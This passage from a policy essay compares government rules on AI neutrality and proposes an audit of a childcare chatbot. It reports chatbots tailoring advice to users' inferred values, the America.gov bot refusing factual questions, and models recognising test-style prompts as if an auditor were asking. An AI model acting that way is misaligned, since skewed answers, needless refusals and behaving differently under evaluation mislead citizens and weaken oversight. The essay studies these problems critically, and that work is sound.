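The ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally. Much of the tailoring researchers have measured is probably a side effect of training, which the ban would not cover. The requirement that models be neutral tools is not expressly limited to intentional acts, though the word "manipulate" suggests intent.

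Truth-seeking is stricter because it doesn't depend on the developer's intentions or the user's outlook. A model that told Ruth that one-year-olds do better at home, and told Helen that they do better in a nursery, would breach it even if nobody planned the difference. Truth-seeking may also cover omissions, because a list that omits the subsidised nursery is a poor answer to a factual question about what support exists. But the order doesn't mention completeness, and a vendor could reply that every statement on the list was true.

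Another gap is that the order places its duty on developers, but an agency often writes the system prompt for its own chatbot. If the team behind America.gov told its models to praise home life to religious parents, the team would have encoded that judgment, not the developers, Google and xAI. The memorandum applies to purchased models regardless of how an agency later modifies them, but it works through the vendor's contract. It lists adjustable system instructions among the controls an agency might want but doesn't limit what the agency may write in them.

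The order also doesn't give citizens a right to neutral advice, since its final section states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. If a vendor breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down. The parent's only role in this process is to send feedback.

### An explicit request

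The Energy Department turned the two principles into contract language in an acquisition letter of 8 May 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Its clause largely settles what "prompted by" means by requiring that, "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", the system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint.

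Ruth's remark about God is not an explicit request, so the broad reading fails here. "Viewpoint" is also wider than "ideology", and the belief that small children belong at home with their mothers is surely a viewpoint. This part of the clause doesn't depend on intention. It still allows tailoring to declared values, because placing the faith-run nursery first for a parent who asked for a religious setting answers her question without promoting religion.

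A vendor could still argue that moving the home-care payment up a list doesn't promote a viewpoint. The clause doesn't settle this, and contracting officers may never have considered it. A vendor could also argue that an answer based on a stored profile is no longer a "default" answer, but that argument would be weak because the clause makes an exception only for explicit requests.

The clause also requires contractors to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. Because the tests must cover demographic bias, a contractor might vary who is asking as well as the question. If the department finds a material breach and the contractor doesn't correct it in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract.

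The Energy Department does not offer childcare, and its clause covers only contracts in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it also leaves out the management contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories. But the clause shows that a few words are enough to exclude inferred values.

Other agencies may use different wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers template language on 20 October 2026. Compliance with the two principles is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the templates to the purchase and its risks. Federal chatbots could therefore follow different versions of neutrality.

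### The agency that runs America.gov

The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more to citizens because it operates America.gov and arranges contracts that other agencies use. During 2026 it tightened its neutrality requirement, then mostly abandoned it.

A March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the two principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft dropped this qualification, so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance. It also listed ways ideological content could enter an answer, including training data choices, later fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. That list would have been useful for a government assistant, where a slant can come from the search step or the instructions as easily as from the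 model.

Contractors objected to the rule. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition saying its members could not "guarantee model neutrality" when they only supplied or ran someone else's model. Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for those models and urged the agency to withdraw the rule. The companies have a point, because a reseller can't retrain a model. But someone has to be responsible for the finished chatbot, and a contractor that writes its instructions or picks its documents controls part of what citizens read.

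The final clause, effective from 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. They have seven days to report a change that makes outputs materially more biased. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

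The word "unsolicited" again points towards the narrow reading, because it suggests ideology is acceptable when a user asks for it. But the word appears only in a list of things the government may test for, and the clause no longer places a matching duty on the contractor. The budget office's memorandum still requires new contracts to include terms on both principles, so the agency may have to put the second principle somewhere else.

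The clause covers chatbots that the government buys, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But America.gov opened three weeks before the clause took effect, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, so citizens can't assume that it applies to the site.

### Neutral between which views?

Critics' best argument is that the order names only one dogma. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. All three of its examples of biased AI involve models that leaned left. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, also conflict here. Truth-seeking requires a model to report research on unconscious bias accurately, including the disagreement about how much it affects behaviour, but a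 vendor worried about the neutrality principle might prefer the model to avoid the subject.

The budget office toned this down. It left DEI out when it restated the second principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that "woke" appears in the memorandum only as part of the order's title, and that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had described the order as mainly aimed at DEI.

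Civil liberties groups doubt that the order is neutral. EFF, a digital rights organisation, sees it as an attempt to make companies change their models to suit the administration's ideology. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) makes a similar argument and predicts more censorship and less reliable AI.

The free-market think tank R Street is uneasy too. In *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, it objects that the order doesn't define "bias", so each administration could aim the rule at different speech. R Street doesn't expect a conflict with the First Amendment, because the order governs only what the government buys, and it considers state laws on algorithmic discrimination a more serious threat. Its concern about definitions applies well to childcare, where one administration might treat the assumption that mothers should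 have careers as ideological dogma, and the next might say the same about the assumption that they should stay at home.

A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the opposite complaint, that the memorandum is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate their own models and gives existing contracts a "free pass". The complaint about existing contracts is a little unfair, since agencies are supposed to amend them where practicable, but a long contract could run for years without the new terms. The complaint about self-evaluation is more serious, because a vendor that chooses its own tests is unlikely to look for tailoring if nobody asks about it.

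In an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated". The principles do seem reasonable when separated from the order's preamble, since few people would want a benefits chatbot to be untruthful or partisan. But the danger of a vague standard with light checks is that vendors can easily comply on paper, and an administration can use it as an excuse to threaten a vendor whose answers it dislikes.

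### Britain, Canada and Australia

The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published by the Government Digital Service in February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials using AI, including understanding its limitations, using it lawfully and responsibly, and keeping meaningful human control. Its advice on fairness covers bias and discrimination, but it has no rule for chatbots that adapt their answers to a citizen's outlook. Because the playbook is guidance, citizens cannot enforce it.

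A separate British standard requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public. These records would be a good place to disclose whether a chatbot uses saved topics, past conversations or guesses about its users.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. Before using a covered system, a department must assess its likely impact and test it for unintended bias. It must also explain the resulting decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge those decisions. But the directive covers only systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An assistant that only tells parents about childcare schemes would normally fall outside it, however much it tailors the list of schemes. If officials used the assistant's summary of a conversation to decide which child got a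 nursery place, the directive would apply.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025, relies mainly on internal accountability. Agencies must name officials responsible for AI and publish statements about how they use AI, including where the public interacts with it directly. Like the British playbook, the policy covers fairness but has no specific rule on tailoring answers to users' values.

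All three countries also require their civil servants to be politically impartial, but these duties do little about a slant that no official intended. The AI rules cover the model, and treat such a slant, if at all, as a kind of bias. An official could follow both sets of rules without ever asking whether the model gives religious and secular parents the same list.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to both companies and public bodies. It contains no principle of political or religious neutrality, but several of its provisions come close to addressing tailoring.

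Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Listing childcare schemes in a different order would fall far short. Hiding the nursery from Ruth would come closer, because she can't make an informed choice without knowing about it. Even then, she would have to show a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm, and an accidental omission would probably not qualify. A related ban prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, but doesn't mention religion.

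The ban on social scoring does refer to "inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. It applies when a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time and the resulting score leads to bad treatment, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. One guess in one conversation is not such a score. But suppose an authority classified parents as religious or secular from years of church tax records, then had its assistant tell one group about fewer nurseries. A lawyer could plausibly argue that the authority was using the tax records against those parents in an unrelated setting.

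The Act also bans systems that classify individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious beliefs or certain other sensitive traits. A government chatbot that guessed a parent's religion from the sound of her voice would probably be illegal. The ban would not cover the same guess based on the words she typed, though data protection law would still apply.

An AI system counts as high-risk if a public authority intends to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A chatbot that only describes the childcare schemes probably isn't high-risk, but one that asks about a parent's income and tells her which schemes she qualifies for may be, especially if officials or applicants treat its answer as final. Its provider would then have to manage risks, check the data for bias and build in automatic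 logging, and the public body would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it. The logs could give a parent some of the evidence she needs to show that the chatbot tailored its answer.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They don't have to tell users that an answer is tailored. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

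National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, and anyone who thinks someone has broken it can complain to them. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

### The rules compared

None of these rules expressly addresses an assistant that guesses a citizen's values from what she writes and tailors its advice accordingly. The EU's bans mention inferred characteristics, but only for social scoring and biometric data. The Energy Department's clause comes closest to a prohibition because it requires an explicit request, although it was written to address bias in purchased systems and does not mention personalization.

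| Rule | Whom it binds | Neutrality | Personalization | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 and memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | No rule, but an exception for judgments the user prompts or can readily see | The agency that buys the model |
| US Energy Department clause | The department's AI contractors, with exceptions | No default preference for a party, ideology or viewpoint | No express rule, but a departure from neutral defaults needs an explicit request | The department, by withholding payment or ending the contract |
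| US GSA clause | Contractors that supply language models under contracts containing the clause | Reasonable efforts to be factual; the government may test for unsolicited ideological content | No express rule | The contracting agency |
| UK AI Playbook | Guidance for public bodies, with no legal force of its own | Fairness; impartiality comes from the Civil Service Code | No rule on values | Departments' own management |
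| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments, for administrative decisions | Tests for unintended bias | No rule on values | Departments and the Treasury Board |
| Australia's government AI policy | Most federal agencies | Fairness; impartiality comes from public service law | No rule on values | Agencies' accountable officials, with oversight by the Digital Transformation Agency |
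| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems, including public bodies | No general duty | Bans some manipulation, social scoring and biometric guesses about beliefs | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |

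## How can an assistant answer contested questions neutrally, and how can that be tested?

None of the government AI rules specifies how an operator's assistant should answer questions that citizens disagree about. This problem arose with America.gov within hours of its launch.

### America.gov's first days

On the morning of 29 September 2026, the chatbot contradicted President Trump, who was launching it, in its answers to Associated Press reporters. Asked about the 2020 election, it replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions, although Trump has called climate change a hoax. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began telling the reporters that it couldn't answer "political questions". According to the AP report, carried by ABC News, it gave the same reply when they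 asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The chatbot's refusals were intermittent. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked it about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down. In the morning it cited official figures showing that they had not. In the afternoon it refused to answer, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. At about 9:15 the next morning, it told an Axios reporter that it didn't provide "political commentary, including election results", and declined to say where Barack Obama was born. But it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, reports that the first reporter was getting answers again by the time the story came out that afternoon.

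The chatbot refused to answer some questions but still contradicted Trump on others. On 30 September, it wouldn't tell the news agency AFP whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, but it rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

Nobody outside the government knows who changed the answers, or whether it was deliberate. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale reported that the administration appeared to have altered the chatbot, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated", and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios' questions about the chatbot's guardrails. David Nesting, a former federal technology official,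 gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question might fall so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that the reply varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle it differently, or the site might be repeating a stored answer, which it can do for up to two hours.

These explanations account well for Wednesday's mixed results, but less well for why the chatbot started refusing several kinds of question during Tuesday's launch event. Someone probably changed an instruction or a filter, but that doesn't show who ordered it or why.

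A week later, the art journalist Adam Schrader put about 40 questions to the chatbot and reported the results in *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words* (Schrader, 2026). It rejected three false premises he had planted. But it summarised an arts agency's page using the term "Super Intelligence" where the page said "artificial intelligence". On the day the chatbot launched, Trump had ordered agencies to adopt the new term. The chatbot also described his July order on the Smithsonian museums mainly as a directive about signs on pavements, and left out the order's finding that the museums' leaders "cannot be trusted" to tell America's story honestly. That omission is more worrying than a refusal, because someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

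### When refusing takes a side

A refusal is easy to defend when someone asks for a value judgement, such as whether Biden was a good president, because it keeps a public body out of an argument that citizens should settle for themselves. But who won the 2020 election is a matter of record. The president denies the result, and a citizen who is told the question is "political" may conclude that the result is still open. Refusing to answer this question therefore helps the president, though less than a false answer would.

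A rule against giving any election results wouldn't solve this. It would formally treat both parties alike but affect them unequally, since hardly anyone disputes who won in 2016 and silence about that election harms nobody. Most neutralists accept policies with unequal effects, but they also want the state to have a neutral reason for them. Sparing the president embarrassment is not a neutral reason, and general caution is a poor reason to withhold a fact that the government itself publishes.

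Still, the reports don't prove that the chatbot singled out Trump for protection. Journalists mostly asked about subjects where his claims conflict with the record, so almost any rule against answering political questions would have led to refusals that favored him. A fair test would use matched questions, such as whether Trump was impeached and whether Bill Clinton was. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system, and that an auditor can detect this only by comparing many answers.

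### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. Some of their reasons are philosophical. People who aim for neutrality are already endorsing values such as tolerance. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position, and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, since nobody can fully know the intentions of a system's makers or predict all its effects. Their other reasons are technical. People with opinions produce and select the training data. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation.

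The point about tolerance is weak, because neutrality between ways of life can rest on values that are not themselves neutral, as Patten's example of Denmark and Norway showed. The point about inaction is much better, and America.gov illustrates it well. But neither point makes neutrality a hopeless aim. Fisher and colleagues agree with Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for approximating it. A childcare assistant also has an easier task than a chatbot that discusses elections, since the law determines which schemes exist.

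The table applies six of the techniques to a question Ruth and Helen might both ask, whether a one-year-old is better off at home or in a nursery.

| Technique | What the assistant does | Same-answer | Same-options | Equal-service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Pass, if it declines for everyone | Pass, because it states nothing to anyone | Fail, because it helps neither parent |
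| Avoidance | Gives a related fact, such as the age at which nurseries accept children | Pass | Pass | Usually fail |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out the main reasonable views | Pass | Pass | Pass, if both parents can find and follow their own view |
| Output transparency | Recommends a nursery, but labels this as one point of view | Pass | Pass | Fail, because Ruth gets the case for somebody else's choice |
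| Uniform neutrality | Gives both parents the same reply, whatever it contains | Pass | Pass | Depends on the reply |
| Reflective neutrality | Favours home for Ruth and a nursery for Helen | Fail | Usually fail | Pass only if it has read them correctly and doesn't repeat their mistakes |

Refusal passes two tests because they only compare answers, but it fails the third because equally useless answers don't meet the minimum standard. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Avoiding a question can also introduce a slant. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model's reply gives the current figure of 30%, they may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

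Reasonable pluralism does best, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and long lists of views tire readers. Reasonable pluralism can also make a weak claim look as good as a strong one, so an assistant should use it for disagreements about values and not for recorded facts.

The other two techniques don't determine what an assistant says. One is to publish a description of the system's biases, and Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" like the labels on food. This would help a journalist or a buyer, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about the bias. The other is to have many systems with different outlooks, so that people can compare them or choose one they like. That may suit newspapers and commercial chatbots, but a parent can't choose a different benefits office. If a government offered a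 conservative assistant and a progressive one, it would be sorting its citizens by political outlook.

An operator has to classify a question before choosing a technique for answering it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree for this, in which a question such as where to vote gets a direct answer. They admit that other questions, such as whether human activity causes climate change, are harder to classify. When they tested models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The researchers thought those questions called for a direct answer, though they acknowledge that this standard was subjective. These models are now old, but an assistant that treats too many questions as open can mislead people as much as one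 that takes sides.

### Asking both sides whether an answer is fair

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes that an answer to a controversial question should win "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share who say so should be the same on every side. To measure this, a survey asks people only whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they like it or agree with it. Stray takes the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept the description.

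Let aᵢ(m) be the share of side i that approves of answer m in this sense. One way to put the proposal into practice is to choose the m that makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible:

maximise over m: min over i of aᵢ(m)

Suppose a public body drafts three answers to the question about one-year-olds and surveys parents who favour each choice. The figures are invented.

| Draft | Approval among parents who favour home | Approval among parents who favour nursery | Lower figure |
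|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about bonding with parents | 88% | 35% | 35% |
| Both views, with what researchers have measured | 66% | 61% | 61% |
| Two vague sentences | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The formula selects the second draft. Requiring strictly equal percentages would select the third, a perverse result because fewer people on each side consider that draft fair. Stray's instruction to choose "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously" supports the formula over strict equality.

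Stray explains why other obvious standards fail. Truthfulness is not enough, because an answer can deceive by selecting true facts. Training a model never to change anyone's mind would be worse, since the model would have to hide good arguments from people who might find them convincing. Stray also acknowledges limits to his own method. Somebody must decide which groups count as sides, and a survey can probably handle only three to five groups. On the most bitter disputes, even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see balanced reporting as biased against them.

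A more serious problem arises when one side is wrong about a fact. If many of a party's supporters believe that fraud decided an election, they may feel that an accurate answer leaves out their perspective, and an evasive answer could get more equal approval from the two sides. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject answers that omit important evidence, but this won't help much if they disagree about what the evidence is. A public body should therefore first settle the facts from official records and research, then use his survey to compare ways of presenting the disagreement about values.

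It should also reject Stray's suggestion that someone who believes the earth is flat should see the strongest case for that belief. He thinks leaving her view out would show her too little respect, but this exception would make the answer depend on the assistant's view of who is asking. Without it, everyone gets the same text, so the method passes the same-answer and same-options tests. The method also comes close to passing the equal-service test, though an answer can represent Ruth's view perfectly and still omit the deadline for the home-care payment.

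Another approach is to measure how conversations with a model change people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups, questions experts, and states its opinions before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, and most of these people discussed proposals that earlier polls had covered. Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. People who talked to the model only about travel showed no such pattern.

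This is encouraging evidence that influence can come from information, not just pressure. However, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a model might move people in the same direction by quite different means. The method suits policy questions better than childcare, because a deliberative poll can't establish whether Ruth should want to stay at home.

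### A menu of viewpoints

Andrew Hall, the political scientist who writes Free Systems, wants chatbots to let people choose a viewpoint openly. In his prototype, a user asks a political question and first gets an answer meant to be neutral. She can then choose an ideological perspective from a menu and read an answer written from that perspective. Hall prefers this to quiet personalization because people often don't have a settled intention that a model could detect. Someone asking about politics may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the chatbot, and a model that predicts what she wants to hear will drift towards agreeing with her.

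Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that both parties' supporters liked neutral answers best. But Hall also mentions research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though these left them less informed. He suggests that people prefer neutral answers when they think it over, but that their immediate reaction is to prefer agreement. If so, a public body has good reason to be careful with satisfaction scores, which probably record the immediate reaction.

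Hall's menu passes the same-answer test if everyone who picks a given perspective gets the same text, because the choice is then part of the question. It passes the same-options test only if each version keeps the complete list of facts and options. How well it serves people depends on which perspectives it offers. One reader of Hall's post asked why the prototype's five perspectives left out social democrats and Greens.

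Hall was writing for AI companies, but a ministry that offered a "Catholic perspective" on childcare would face the extra difficulty of deciding what Catholics believe. Hall suggests that companies could ask political groups to write their own perspectives, but a state that invited some churches and not others would create a new dispute. A ministry can avoid this by basing the menu on features of the service. Parents could ask to see more about religious settings, time at home or long opening hours, and the ministry could answer without describing any group's beliefs.

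### The Dutch test of voting advice

In October 2025, ahead of a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had tested several, including ones from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and called them "unreliable and clearly biased". According to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026), the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and largely ignored the political centre. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones because they had little information about the local ones.

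The chatbots matched people's opinions to parties badly, which is a different problem from flattery. People whose views fitted a centrist or local party got worse advice than others, a clear failure under the equal-service test. Comparing the answers two users received would not have been enough to reveal this, because users with different opinions should get different recommendations. The authority needed to know which party each set of opinions fitted. The Wahl-O-Mat avoids the problem by publishing its formula and using the parties' own answers.

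Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, criticise the authority. They ask why chatbots should be more neutral than the partisan newspapers and talk shows Europeans already use, and how anyone could measure neutrality neutrally. They worry that a future government could use vague rules about AI's "systemic risks" to suppress political speech, and they prefer many competing models with different outlooks.

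Theirs is a good argument against regulating what private companies' chatbots may say, but it doesn't apply to a government's own assistant. A ministry that corrects its chatbot suppresses nobody's speech, and citizens can't switch to a competitor. Their question about measurement does apply, though it is easier to answer for some things than for others. For example, people who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a list includes a certain party or nursery.

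Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because conventional voting tools attract educated people who already follow politics, while chatbots might reach others. Erikson would prefer independent audits, which universities or civil society groups could carry out if no suitable public agency exists.

### An audit for the childcare assistant

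Suppose a town wants to know whether its assistant passes the same-options test before parents start to use it. An outside team could test it like this:

1. Using the official rules, write a checklist of what every parent in a given situation should learn. For each of the three schemes, the list has the scheme's name, who qualifies, what it pays or costs, and how to apply. That makes twelve items.
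2. Fix the child's age, the family's income, the town and the parents' working hours. Then write a message from Ruth, one from Helen and one from a parent who makes a remark of similar length about painting the kitchen.
3. Write 50 versions of each message, because different signs of the same outlook can have different effects.
4. Send each version 20 times, always in a new conversation, at random times over a week. This gives 1,000 answers per parent.
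5. Remove the parent's message and any greeting that gives her outlook away, so that the scorer doesn't know who asked. Mark which of the twelve items the answer states correctly. A refusal scores zero.
6. Compare the scores with limits chosen before the test, and publish everything except some of the wordings.

The team needs to spread the runs over time because a site that stores its answers, as America.gov does, might otherwise return the same answer hundreds of times. The team should also keep some wordings private so that the operator can't adjust the assistant to pass the test without fixing the problem.

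The town might set two limits. Every parent must hear about each scheme in at least 90% of answers, which catches a scheme that the assistant hides from everyone. And the rates for any two parents must differ by less than five percentage points, which catches tailoring. The team shouldn't pass an assistant just because it found no statistically significant difference, since a very small test would hardly ever find one. It should pass the assistant only if the results rule out a gap of five points or more. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that mention a scheme to each parent, and n is the number of answers per parent, a rough 95% interval for the gap is

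(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here are some invented results for the scheme names, with n = 1,000.

| Scheme | Ruth hears of it | Helen hears of it | Gap in percentage points, with interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care payment | 98.0% | 97.2% | 0.8 (−0.5 to 2.1) | Pass |
| Subsidised nursery | 91.0% | 98.5% | 7.5 (5.6 to 9.4) | Fail |
| Faith-run nursery | 96.0% | 91.5% | 4.5 (2.4 to 6.6) | Fail, because the gap could be above five |

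All six rates are above 90%, so this assistant would have passed an audit that only checked for missing schemes. With only 100 answers per parent, an assistant that told both parents about a scheme exactly 95% of the time could not pass, because the interval would be about six points either way. In practice the interval should be somewhat wider than the formula gives, because the 20 answers to each wording tend to resemble each other. The team can allow for this by comparing averages across the 50 wordings, and should report the worst wording separately.

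The five-point limit is a judgement. If 2,000 parents like Ruth used the assistant each year with a five-point gap, about 100 more of them would miss a scheme than if the assistant treated them like Helen. A town that finds this too many should set a stricter limit and pay for more runs.

A language model can do most of the scoring, but people should check a sample. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which neutrality technique each answer used, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. It is much easier to judge whether an answer states the application deadline, which is another reason to use a checklist rather than ask a model whether an answer is neutral.

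The team can use the same runs for the same-answer test if it also records the order of the schemes and any recommendation. The equal-service test requires real parents. The team could ask them what they want from childcare, show them the assistant's answer, and measure how many find the scheme that fits and how long they take. If 90% of parents who want a nursery succeed but only 60% of those who want to stay at home do, the answer needs rewriting, even if both groups get the same answer.

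The audit should also include a few contested questions in mirrored pairs, such as "Is nursery bad for a one-year-old?" and "Is staying at home bad for a one-year-old?" The team can compare how often the assistant refuses each one, and use Stray's survey to ask parents on both sides whether the answers are fair. The town should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the official pages. It should also run a short version every day, since America.gov's answers changed within hours.

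### What the audit would miss

Officials write the rules behind the checklist, so if they forget a grant for childminders, an assistant that never mentions it will still get full marks. Parents' groups with different outlooks should therefore check the list before the test.

An assistant could also state all twelve items to both parents and still steer them by tone. Wise, Zhou and colleagues found that chatbots with the same accurate facts could shift people's preferences by framing those facts differently. The assistant's team could ask readers which scheme each answer seems to favour, but it is hard to say how much warmth is too much.

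Invented parents also differ from real ones. The personas won't cover every outlook, and single messages won't reveal effects that appear only after a long conversation or when the assistant can see a signed-in parent's records. Models may also recognise the style of a test, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that when a question came without a persona, models answered as if an auditor were asking. Using real parents' messages, with their consent, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

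Finally, the audit checks only how the assistant describes the town's schemes. If the town pays three times as much towards a nursery place as it pays a parent who stays at home, the assistant can explain this accurately to Ruth and Helen and pass every test, even if the payments themselves favour one idea of family life.
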